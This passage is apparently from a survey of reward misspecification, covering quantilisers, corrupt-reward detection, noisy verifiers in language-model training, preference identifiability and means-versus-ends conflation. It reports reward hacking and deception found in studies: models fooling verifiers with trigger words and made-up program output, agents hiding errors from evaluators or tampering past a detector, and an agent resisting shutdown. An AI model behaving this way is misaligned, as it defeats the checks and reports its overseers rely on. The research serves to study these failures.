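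In the version by Everitt and colleagues, the agent visits every state, lists those with a reading of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. In an easy environment with |S| states, at least a fraction 1 − δ of them make the list. In the worst case, q of these are corrupt and worth nothing, while the rest are worth at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least:

δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|))

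The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which limits the average regret to:

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06. In the example with ten states and two false readings, the best threshold is about 0.55, so the agent chooses among the five states with readings of 0.6 to 1.0. One of these has a true reward of 0.1, and the average true reward of the five is 0.62, compared with the 0.1 that the evidential agent earned.

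Randomising helps only because a maximiser tends to go to corrupt states. If corruption were spread randomly across states, choosing at random would achieve nothing. It also matters what the agent randomises over. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state with an observed reward of 0.99, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. An agent that occasionally picks a random action will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while a quantiliser picks randomly between the two states and so ends up in the uncorrupted one half the time.

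The researchers tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile read 1 and was worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared quantilisers with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and mostly takes the best, and with a softmax version that chooses more randomly. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs:

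| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning's average observed reward was about 0.92 in each case, which gave no sign of a problem. The quantilisers received far more true reward, but their results varied greatly between runs because each result depended on which tile the agent picked. The results with one goal tile don't fit the theory well. All three thresholds should allow the same two tiles, one uncorrupted and one corrupt, for an average true reward of about 0.45, but with δ = 0.8 the agent must have ended up on the corrupt tile in about 19 runs out of 20.

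In most real tasks, an agent can't collect reward by staying in one state, so Everitt and colleagues also define a quantiliser that chooses among policies. It favours policies that collect reward from many states, because a few corrupt states can't account for most of the reward. The guarantee is much weaker, and they describe the algorithm as unsuitable for practical use.

Taylor's original quantiliser starts from human demonstrations instead of a list of states. It ranks the demonstrated actions by the proxy reward and imitates a random one from, for example, the top 10 percent. It therefore takes any action at most ten times as often as the demonstrators did. If the demonstrators' actions cause an average hidden harm of 1, the quantiliser's cause an average of at most 10, however inaccurate the proxy is. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*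 that quantilising gives the best guarantee when there is a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action, but no limit on how far it can overrate one. In the opposite case, it is safer either to maximise the proxy or to imitate the demonstrators.

Carey tested quantilisers on a driving task, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The quantilisers beat the agents that maximised the proxy in all three, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot. In pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

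### Detecting corrupt states

An agent may be able to recognise a false reading if it knows how the true reward varies between similar states. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. They also assume that the observed rewards of corrupt states break this limit more severely than those of any uncorrupted state.

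In the test grid, distance is the number of moves between two squares. The observed reward is 11 on a corner square, but 7 and 6 on the squares next to it. Rewards one move apart can differ by at most 1, so at least one of these observed rewards must be false. The algorithm ranks the states by how badly they break this rule and marks them as corrupt, worst first, until the remaining states are consistent. It then gives each corrupt state the lowest reward allowed by its neighbours that are not marked corrupt. For the corner, this is 7 − 1 = 6, which happens to be its true reward.

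An ordinary agent went straight to a corrupt corner and earned a true reward of 48 per episode. An agent with the detector earned 64, the same as an agent trained on the true rewards, though it needed about twice as many episodes to learn. The same happened on a second map, where every good route passed through a corrupt square.

The designer has to supply the distance function, and a poor choice could make the detector reject correct rewards, since a dirt square next to lava, for example, may really be worth far more than the lava. The detector could also miss a fault that grows gradually from one state to the next. Uesato and colleagues found a similar weakness in a different kind of detector, a neural network trained to recognise tampering. It worked well on an agent that had never encountered it. But an agent trained with the detector in place learned to move the blocks a little at a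 time and tampered without being stopped in 46 percent of episodes.

### False rewards in language model training

Developers now train many language models with a verifier, a program that checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier may accept a fraction f₊ of wrong answers and reject a fraction f₋ of right ones. If these errors are random, the average reward is f₊ for a wrong answer and 1 − f₋ for a right one. The difference is:

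J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

For example, if the verifier accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 30 percent of right ones, J is 0.5, half its value for a perfect verifier. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a model will learn more slowly when J is between 0 and 1, learn nothing when it is zero, and get worse when it is negative. A negative J is much like the mirror world, because the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, and the model can't detect this from the rewards alone.

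Models can learn despite many random errors in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72 percent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 76 percent after training with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when the rewards for 30 percent of the questions were reversed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows that a model still learns in the right direction on average if the verifier reverses all the rewards for a question together, at random and less than half the time. This result depends on the errors being random and does not hold for faulty verifiers in general.

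Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger. They trained models on arithmetic problems with a verifier that was correct except that it accepted any answer containing a particular word. As in the shower, the reading for these answers is 1 whatever the true reward. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64 percent, compared with 86 percent under a correct verifier. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent.

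The difference came from the behaviour that accompanied each word. A model that began with "Certainly" usually went on to do the arithmetic properly. Models used the word "python" by writing something like a Python program and then making up its output. The researchers measured how much the answers containing a given phrase differed in quality from the average answer at the start of training. Common phrases led to collapse if they appeared in worse answers and to a plateau if they appeared in better ones.

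The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the models turned out. In another test, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. When the researchers restricted it to answers that were too high, or to ones that were too low, it made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up worse. As in the theorem about evidential agents, a few false rewards can do a lot of damage if the agent tends to seek them.

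False rejections were less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Correct answers could still earn a reward once the model found a form that the verifier accepted.

Egashira and colleagues also used a correct verifier for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten prevented most of the plateau, but preventing collapse required using it for one step in two. In the theory of decoupled feedback, a single report from a safe state is enough to determine another state's true reward. These models needed far more correct feedback because ordinary training doesn't distinguish reliable rewards from unreliable ones. In most cases, they kept using the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

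Developers can also try to repair the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a language model as the judge in 10 training runs on mathematics problems. Five runs collapsed, mostly because the model being trained learned to give empty answers that the judge accepted. Retraining the judge on known tricks prevented these collapses, but a new search found other tricks that fooled the retrained judge 9 to 31 percent of the time.

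A model may also improve for reasons that have little to do with the reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still did well on new problems when almost all the training answers were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so something else must have caused the improvement. Researchers disagree about what, but the model may have already seen the test problems, since it could reproduce the rest of a problem more than half the time when given the first 60 percent.

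## Can the data show whether the goal or the signal was misunderstood?

A robot can also learn from what people choose. If the owner keeps picking one arrangement of the room over another, those choices are evidence about the goal, and their reliability depends on how often the owner chooses what they want. When the robot ends up with the wrong goal, the choices alone often can't show whether it misjudged what the owner wants or how the owner chooses.

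### One number from two unknowns

Most methods assume a logistic choice model. The probability that the owner chooses A over B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B)))

V_A and V_B are the values of the two options to the owner, and β is the rationality parameter. Suppose the owner chooses a tidy desk over an untouched one 88 percent of the time. At least three explanations fit:

| β | Value of a tidy desk minus value of an untouched desk | Predicted choice of the tidy desk |
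|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 1 | 88% |
| −1 | −2 | 88% |

The data determine only the product of the two numbers. With a thousand more choices, we could estimate the 88 percent more precisely, but we still couldn't work out the two numbers separately. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in competitive games.

The owner prefers a tidy desk in both of the first two rows of the table, so the difference between the rows is often harmless. It matters if the robot has to weigh tidying against a known penalty. If the penalty is 1.5, tidying is worthwhile when a tidy desk is worth 2 more than a messy one, but not when it is worth 1 more.

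The last row describes an owner who wants the desk left alone and systematically chooses the opposite. Few people do this in general, but many do it in some part of their lives, like the person who wants to eat healthily but nearly always eats cake. Random mistakes are much less of a problem. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a Bayesian model used other players' choices to estimate how altruistic they were. Its estimates correlated with the truth at about 0.94 for the most consistent players and about 0.8 for the most erratic.

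### Why simplicity does not settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalised the problem. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An explanation fits if p(R) is the policy the person follows.

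Even a robot that knows what the person would do in every situation can't rule out any reward, because for each reward there is a planner that produces this behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward. The agent in the mirror-world theorem has the same problem, because its reward readings could be false in any way.

Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that the person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing. The program for either explanation contains little more than a description of the behaviour.

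A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would have to include facts like this. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture.

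"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that simplicity can't separate a goal from its opposite. Suppose a person's behaviour is explained by a reward function R and a way of planning p. The same behaviour is also explained by (−p, −R), in which the person has the opposite goal but reverses it before acting on it. The program for this second explanation is only slightly longer, if at all. A robot that considered the two equally likely would give every act an average value of zero, so it would learn nothing about what to do from watching the person. The proof assumes a programming language that can express basic operations such as negation briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know that explanation first.

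In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and two opposite goals could explain why. She may want to win money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

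If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest. If Alice is human, we could watch her play other hands, including some where she knows Bob's cards, but we would have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

### Assumptions that help

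People do judge each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. Even a weak one, such as the assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want, can rule out the explanation in which Alice does everything in reverse.

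The robot still needs such assumptions when it uses several kinds of feedback, because the theorem covers a person's whole policy, which includes what they say and write as well as what they choose. But having several kinds of feedback becomes very useful once the robot can trust one of them. Suppose the owner's written instructions about the desk can be assumed correct. The robot can then check how often the owner's choices about the desk match those instructions, and use the result to interpret choices about the shelf, as long as the owner is equally careful about the desk and the shelf.

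Economists use a similar method. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it is easier to infer people's beliefs when we can treat their reward as known. Its example is a server in a game, whose reward is 1 for winning and 0 otherwise.

Designers can also use what psychologists know about particular biases. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing β from one comparison to the next, whereas standard methods keep it fixed. Suppose answer A's reward is either 2 higher or 2 lower than answer B's. With β = 1, one choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by 7.4. If A is much longer and people tend to favour long answers, the designer might set β to 0.1 for this comparison, and the same choice would multiply the odds by only 1.2. This makes the biased choice count for less, but it doesn't reveal what an unbiased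 person would have chosen.

Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a method that starts by assuming a person is noisily rational, then adapts to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. The initial assumption of noisy rationality is the method's normative assumption.

### How much a correct model leaves open

The computer scientist Joar Skalse has studied how much of the reward would still be unknown if the robot's model of human choice were exactly right. The answer depends on which model that is.

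The simplest model assumes that people always take the best action. Their choices then reveal only which action is best. If the owner always vacuums first, we can't tell whether they would rather mop or dust if the vacuum cleaner breaks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) similarly finds that when people are still learning and their mistakes become negligible over time, we can in general infer only which action they prefer in each state.

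The Boltzmann-rational model extends the logistic formula to choices with long-term consequences. People's choices reveal much more under this model, because it assumes that they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so the frequency of each mistake shows how bad the person thinks it is. But there are still fewer independent choice probabilities than unknown rewards. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 unknown rewards but only 20 independent probabilities, since the three in each state must sum to one.

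Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe exactly what remains unknown under this model and under a related one based on entropy. The true reward could differ from the inferred one in two ways. One is potential shaping, which replaces R with:

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ can assign any number to each state, which accounts for the 10 missing values. For example, the robot might get 5 for entering the kitchen and lose 5 for leaving it. If these amounts are properly discounted, they cancel out over any route, apart from a constant that depends on where the robot started. The reward can also differ in how it is divided among an action's outcomes. An action that leads to a coin flip might earn 1 either way, or 2 for heads and 0 for tails.

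Neither difference changes the ranking of policies, so with enough data and a correct model, including the right β, the robot would rank all policies correctly. But this holds only in the environment where it learned. If the coin later lands heads 90 percent of the time, the action is still worth 1 under the first version of the reward but 1.8 under the second.

### When the model is slightly wrong

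No model of human choice will be exactly right. Skalse (2025) points out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete model would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. Researchers can add known biases by hand or learn them from data, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists attempts at both. Some error will remain, so it is important to know whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

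Skalse and Abate study a robot that infers a reward from the person's behaviour using an incorrect model. They measure the distance between this reward and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means that the two rank all policies the same way, and exactly opposite rewards are at distance 1. They first remove harmless differences, such as potential shaping and scale, because otherwise doubling every reward would look like a large error and reversing a very small reward would look like a tiny one. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

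Suppose the owner would choose the tidy desk 50.5 percent of the time if the robot's model were right, but a slight habit that the model omits lowers this to 49.5 percent. The robot then wrongly infers that the owner prefers an untouched desk. This mistake may not matter if the owner hardly cares about the desk, but an owner who cares a great deal and chooses almost at random would produce the same percentages. Small errors do less harm when preferences show clearly in behaviour. If the owner chooses the tidy desk 87 percent of the time instead of 88, the inferred product of β and the difference in value falls only from 2.0 to 1.9.

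### Options that the person never considered

A robot can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging, without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

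The researchers tested such mistakes on four grid maps with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set of routes. One robot knew which routes were in the set, and another had a mistaken idea of it. The table shows how much less true reward the mistaken robot earned on average, over 24 cases of each kind:

| Robot's mistake about the options | Was the best route really available? | Mean loss |
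|---|---|---|
| Left out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added imaginary options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Did both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added imaginary options | No | 0.228 |
| Did both | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, so the robot usually behaved as well as if it had known the person's real options. Some mistakes helped by making it more confident of the right answer. Freedman and colleagues prove that gains and losses cancel out on average if the person would choose the same route from the real options as from the options the robot assumes, and if the two sets are equally likely to be swapped.

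The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad results, the worst of which was 24.7. In one example, the person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed they could have taken several shorter routes with less lava. The person's choice looked like the worst available, so the robot inferred that they wanted to spend a long time walking through lava.

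Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should assume too many options rather than too few, because it is then less likely to omit real options that would make the person's choice look sensible. This doesn't always work. In the peanut example, the shopper saw only one packet but the robot assumes there were more options, so the shopper's choice still looks like the worst possible. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot thought they had also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. This small mistake resulted in a loss of 0.666.

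The robot can detect its mistake if the person makes a choice it thought was impossible. Otherwise, the choice could mean either that the person likes flashy packaging or that they didn't notice the cheap packet. More observations of the same shelf won't help the robot tell which is true, but moving the cheap packet to eye level might.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and a reward model learns from their choices. If evaluators see everything the system did and their choices follow the logistic model, their comparisons determine the value of every sequence of events, up to a constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when evaluators see only part of what the system did.

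In their main example, an AI agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a software package that needs it. The evaluator reads only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, install it with a command that hides any error message, or stop. Stopping here is worth 1 in total, a successful installation 11, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. If the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. Suppose they consider the two equally likely, and the installation succeeds half the time:

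| Policy | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The evaluator values a hidden failure at −2, the average of 1 and −5, and a visible one at −4, so training favours hiding errors. In general, if hiding a failure carries an extra penalty of r, training favours hiding it whenever the evaluator's probability that a missing message means a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r). Here r = 1, so the evaluator would have to be at least 83 percent sure of a hidden failure for training to stop favouring hiding.

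An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10 percent of the time and the evaluator is 90 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should stop, but to the evaluator, stopping appears to be worth −4.4, while a normal installation appears to be worth its true value of −2.5. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up true reward to avoid looking worse than it is, and they call the error-hiding policy deceptive inflation. They prove that if what the evaluator sees doesn't depend on chance, a policy that looks best but isn't must show overjustification, deceptive inflation, or both when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

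The evaluator in this example has the right goal and reasonable beliefs. The mistake is in the reward model, which assumes the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues tried to correct this by including the evaluator's beliefs in the model. In four simulated settings, standard training never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

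Even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs can leave the goal unclear. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent used the error-hiding command. If the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely, their comparisons reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. The data would fit a value of 11 for each, but also 1 for an ordinary success and 21 for a success with the error-hiding command. An agent trained on the second pair of values would learn to hide errors.

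If no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values. Lang and colleagues assume that the rest of the choice model is exactly right, so this result need not conflict with Skalse and Abate's conclusion. Their bound on these errors can also be very loose if some outcomes look almost the same to the evaluator.

### A low β as a warning

All of these methods assume that the true goal is among the robot's candidates. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to check this. The robot infers β along with the goal, and all candidates are scaled to the same overall size so that their β values can be compared. If every candidate needs a low β to explain what the person did, perhaps none of them is right.

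In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's possible goals covered only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct goal. When people tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, which none of the robot's possible goals covered, it found no goal likely, and β was low for all of them.

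In another study, 12 participants pushed the robot arm to correct it as it moved. One version of the robot used a fixed β, and the other estimated β and learned less from corrections it couldn't explain. When people corrected something outside the robot's candidates, such as the angle of the cup, the version that estimated β had significantly lower regret, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes. When the robot already had the right candidate, the two versions didn't differ significantly.

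But β can also be low when the correct goal is among the robot's candidates. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The mathematically best route goes straight down and then along the tabletop, so single demonstrations matched the correct goal poorly. The robot identified the goal only when it combined all 12 demonstrations. Mistaken assumptions about a person's options or beliefs could presumably lower β as well.

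The warning is also weaker evidence if it is often false. Suppose the true goal is missing in 20 percent of tasks, and β is low in 90 percent of those but also in 30 percent of the others, because people are clumsy. A low β then raises the probability that the goal is missing from 20 percent to only 43 percent. The right response also depends on the cause. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask for clarification or ignore a correction it can't explain. Ignoring the correction makes sense if someone bumped into the robot's arm by accident, but not if they pushed it to keep hot coffee off their lap.

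A wrong goal can also get a high β. In one test, the person was in a different position, and some routes that kept the coffee away from them also kept it away from the laptop. From these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Someone who consistently acts against their own wishes could mislead the robot in the same way if the opposite goal is among the candidates, because that goal will explain their behaviour perfectly and get a high β.

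Repeated demonstrations can help the robot interpret a low β. A clumsy person's errors should vary from one attempt to the next, while someone with a goal that the robot hasn't considered should keep departing from its predictions in the same direction. But a person with a consistent bias would do that too, so the robot would still need to ask whether the person wants the pattern, or assume an answer.

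## What happens when a learned reward treats a means as the goal?

An AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she prefers ice cream but thinks vegetables are healthier, it should look for healthier ice cream. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use this example to introduce a kind of reward misspecification in which a learned reward treats a means (eating vegetables) as an end. They prove that even a small error of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour. The error can arise even if Alice makes no mistakes, considers every option and sees everything the assistant does, so it is separate from the other ambiguities in choice data.

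### A robot on a ladder

The reward of a state is how good it is to be there. Its value is how much reward a person can expect from that point on. Marklund and colleagues count each reward relative to r*, the best average reward per step that any policy can earn:

V(s) = E[(r(s₀) − r*) + (r(s₁) − r*) + …], starting from s₀ = s

A state that is only a means has a high value but little or no reward. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree κ, a number above 0 and at most 1, if:

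c · r̂(s) + k = (1 − κ) · r(s) + κ · V(s)

Here c can be any positive number and k any constant, because neither affects which policy is best. The proxy is almost the true reward when κ is close to 0 and consists entirely of value when κ is 1.

The paper's main example has three states, which we can picture as stages in the work of an apple-picking robot. On most days the robot waits under the tree and gets a reward of 0. Each day there is a 1 percent chance that an apple ripens and the robot climbs a ladder. A day on the ladder gives a reward of -1. The robot can then stay on the ladder or pick the apple, which gives a reward of 100. After picking it, the robot has to go back to waiting.

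A robot that picks every apple spends, per apple, an average of 100 days waiting, one day on the ladder and one day picking. It earns (−1 + 100) / 102 ≈ 0.97 per day, which is the best possible average. A robot that stays on the ladder forever earns −1 per day, which is the worst.

Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of 5 for a day on the ladder. Picking apples then averages 105 / 102 ≈ 1.03 per day and staying on the ladder gives 5, so the robot never picks an apple. Any ladder reward above 0.99 would have the same effect. Yet during ordinary apple picking, the correlation between this proxy and the true reward is 0.998, so a proxy can predict the true reward very well there and still lead to terrible results when the robot maximizes it.

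The value of the ladder shows how little conflation is needed. A robot on the ladder is about to earn 99 in two days, when it would normally earn 1.94, so being on the ladder is worth 97.06 more than waiting. If we set the proxy reward for waiting to 0, the results are:

| Degree of conflation κ | Proxy reward for a day on the ladder | Proxy reward per day from picking apples | Proxy reward per day from staying on the ladder |
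|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true reward) | −1 | 0.97 | −1 |
| 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 97.06 | 1.92 | 97.06 |

The best policy changes when κ is just over 0.02. The paper's first theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if the final reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the waiting state is small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy earns a true average of −1. The proof in the paper's extended version (2025) requires the chance to be below κ/3 and the reward to be above 9/κ². For κ = 0.03, the chance must be below 1 percent and the reward above 10,000. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since a reward of 100 was enough in the table.

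### Why people's choices reveal value

When people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, the usual method for learning a reward assumes that they judge each clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it, and choose according to the logistic formula. But people also think about what will happen next. If a clip ends with a household robot taking the vacuum cleaner out of the cupboard, the owner will probably like it, even though the floor is no cleaner yet.

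*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, the reward within the clip plus the value of the state where it ends.

Suppose an apple is worth only 3. Being on the ladder is then worth 1.96 more than waiting. The owner compares two clips that both begin with the robot waiting. The next day, the robot is still waiting in one clip and is on the ladder in the other. The first day is the same in both, so the choice depends only on the value of the second, and the owner picks the ladder 88 percent of the time. An algorithm that assumes the owner counts only the reward within each clip will conclude that a day on the ladder is worth 1.96 more than a day of waiting, when it is actually worth 1 less. More comparisons of this kind would only increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong estimate.

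The second theorem shows that this happens in any environment when people choose by the bootstrapped return but the algorithm assumes they choose by the partial return. The theorem also assumes that there is unlimited data, that every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and that the comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain. Under these conditions, the learned reward is exactly the value function plus a constant.

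The third theorem applies this to the three-state example, for a person whose values are correct. If ε is the chance of leaving the waiting state and M is the final reward, every policy that maximises the learned reward earns −1 whenever:

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

With ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 1.01, so the robot gets stuck in nearly every case where an apple is worth the climb. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say this mixture also causes severe misalignment, though the theorem doesn't cover that case.

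Some evidence suggests that people choose by what they expect to happen. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that two models that include expected outcomes fit a set of human preferences better than the partial return does. Neither model is the bootstrapped return, which the paper leaves to future work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people judge unfinished step-by-step reasoning by imagining how it will continue, and may reverse their preference if they expect it to go badly. *SP3O* (2026) notes that most methods still assume the partial return.

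### When the harm is severe

Marklund and colleagues expect severe harm in environments where states with high reward, like the apple, are hard to revisit, and where the agent can often revisit some states that have high value but well below average reward, like the ladder.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward in 2018 climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, which suggests that it included the value of getting closer to the key. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent could collect the final reward only once, but it could keep collecting reward by staying on the ladder.

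Another hypothetical example in the paper is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. A reward function learned from transcripts of their sessions might reward each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Similarly, an agent rewarded for taking steps towards its own shutdown has a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

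These are illustrations, and the paper reports no experiments of its own. The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real systems, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

Rewarding a means can also be useful. For example, the simulated bird ate far more worms with a novelty reward. Potential shaping is safe even if the bonus for entering a state is the state's full value, because the agent loses the bonus when it leaves. The apple robot would gain 97 for climbing the ladder and lose it all by the time it was waiting again. Staying on the ladder would bring no further bonus, so the robot would still earn −1 per day. A bicycle-riding agent from 1998 earned reward for moving closer to its destination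 but lost none for moving away, and it learned to circle the destination at varying distances.

Knox and colleagues found that the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, can safely serve as a reward. But agents did badly in their tests when they maximised a learned reward that only approximated the optimal advantage.

### Would it help to be uncertain about means and ends?

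Suppose the apple robot considers two candidates for the true reward. In the first, the ladder is a means, and a day on it reduces the reward by 1. In the second, the owner wants the robot on the ladder for its own sake, and the value function is the true reward. The robot assigns a probability of 97 percent to the first candidate.

A robot that maximises the average of the two candidates will stay on the ladder forever. The average is 0.97 · r + 0.03 · V, the proxy with κ = 0.03 in the table. Averaging over these candidates is therefore the same as conflating them, and the first theorem applies even though the robot is nearly certain of the truth. The unlikely candidate dominates the average because it assigns 97 to a day on the ladder, while the other assigns only about 1 to a day of picking apples.

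A robot that plans for the worst case avoids this mistake, because staying on the ladder could earn −1 per day, while picking apples earns at least 0.97. The method of Liu and colleagues, which considers every reward with a given correlation to the proxy, would also work for the proxy that pays 5. If the base policy is to pick apples and the assumed correlation is the true 0.998, the method's formula gives −1 as the worst case for staying on the ladder. However, that base policy is already the best one, so the method can't improve on it.

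The robot could also ask whether the owner wants it on the ladder for its own sake. If it asks once and then acts on the answer, its expected reward is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 97.06 ≈ 3.85 per day, compared with 1.94 if it doesn't ask. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) make the same point with King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. A genie that knew it was uncertain about the king's reward could have asked whether he meant food too.

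The designer can describe this as goal uncertainty (whether the ladder is an end) or reliability uncertainty (whether the owner chose by reward or by value). As with a faulty sensor, the second description makes it easier to remember that the errors are linked. If the owner says the ladder is only a means, the robot should also become less sure of the reward it learned for every other state from the same kind of comparison.

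### Learning ends and means separately

An algorithm needs separate reward and value functions to represent this uncertainty. Marklund and Van Roy show that it can learn both from the same comparisons, because reward counts at every step of a clip and value counts only at the end.

Suppose the owner compares two clips of four days. In one, the robot waits for two days, spends one on the ladder and then picks the apple. In the other, it waits for one day, spends two on the ladder and then picks the apple. Both clips end in the same state, so the value of that state cancels out. The first clip's total reward is higher by 1, so the owner prefers it 73 percent of the time. An algorithm can infer from this that the ladder is worse than waiting, even though the owner likes clips that end on the ladder.

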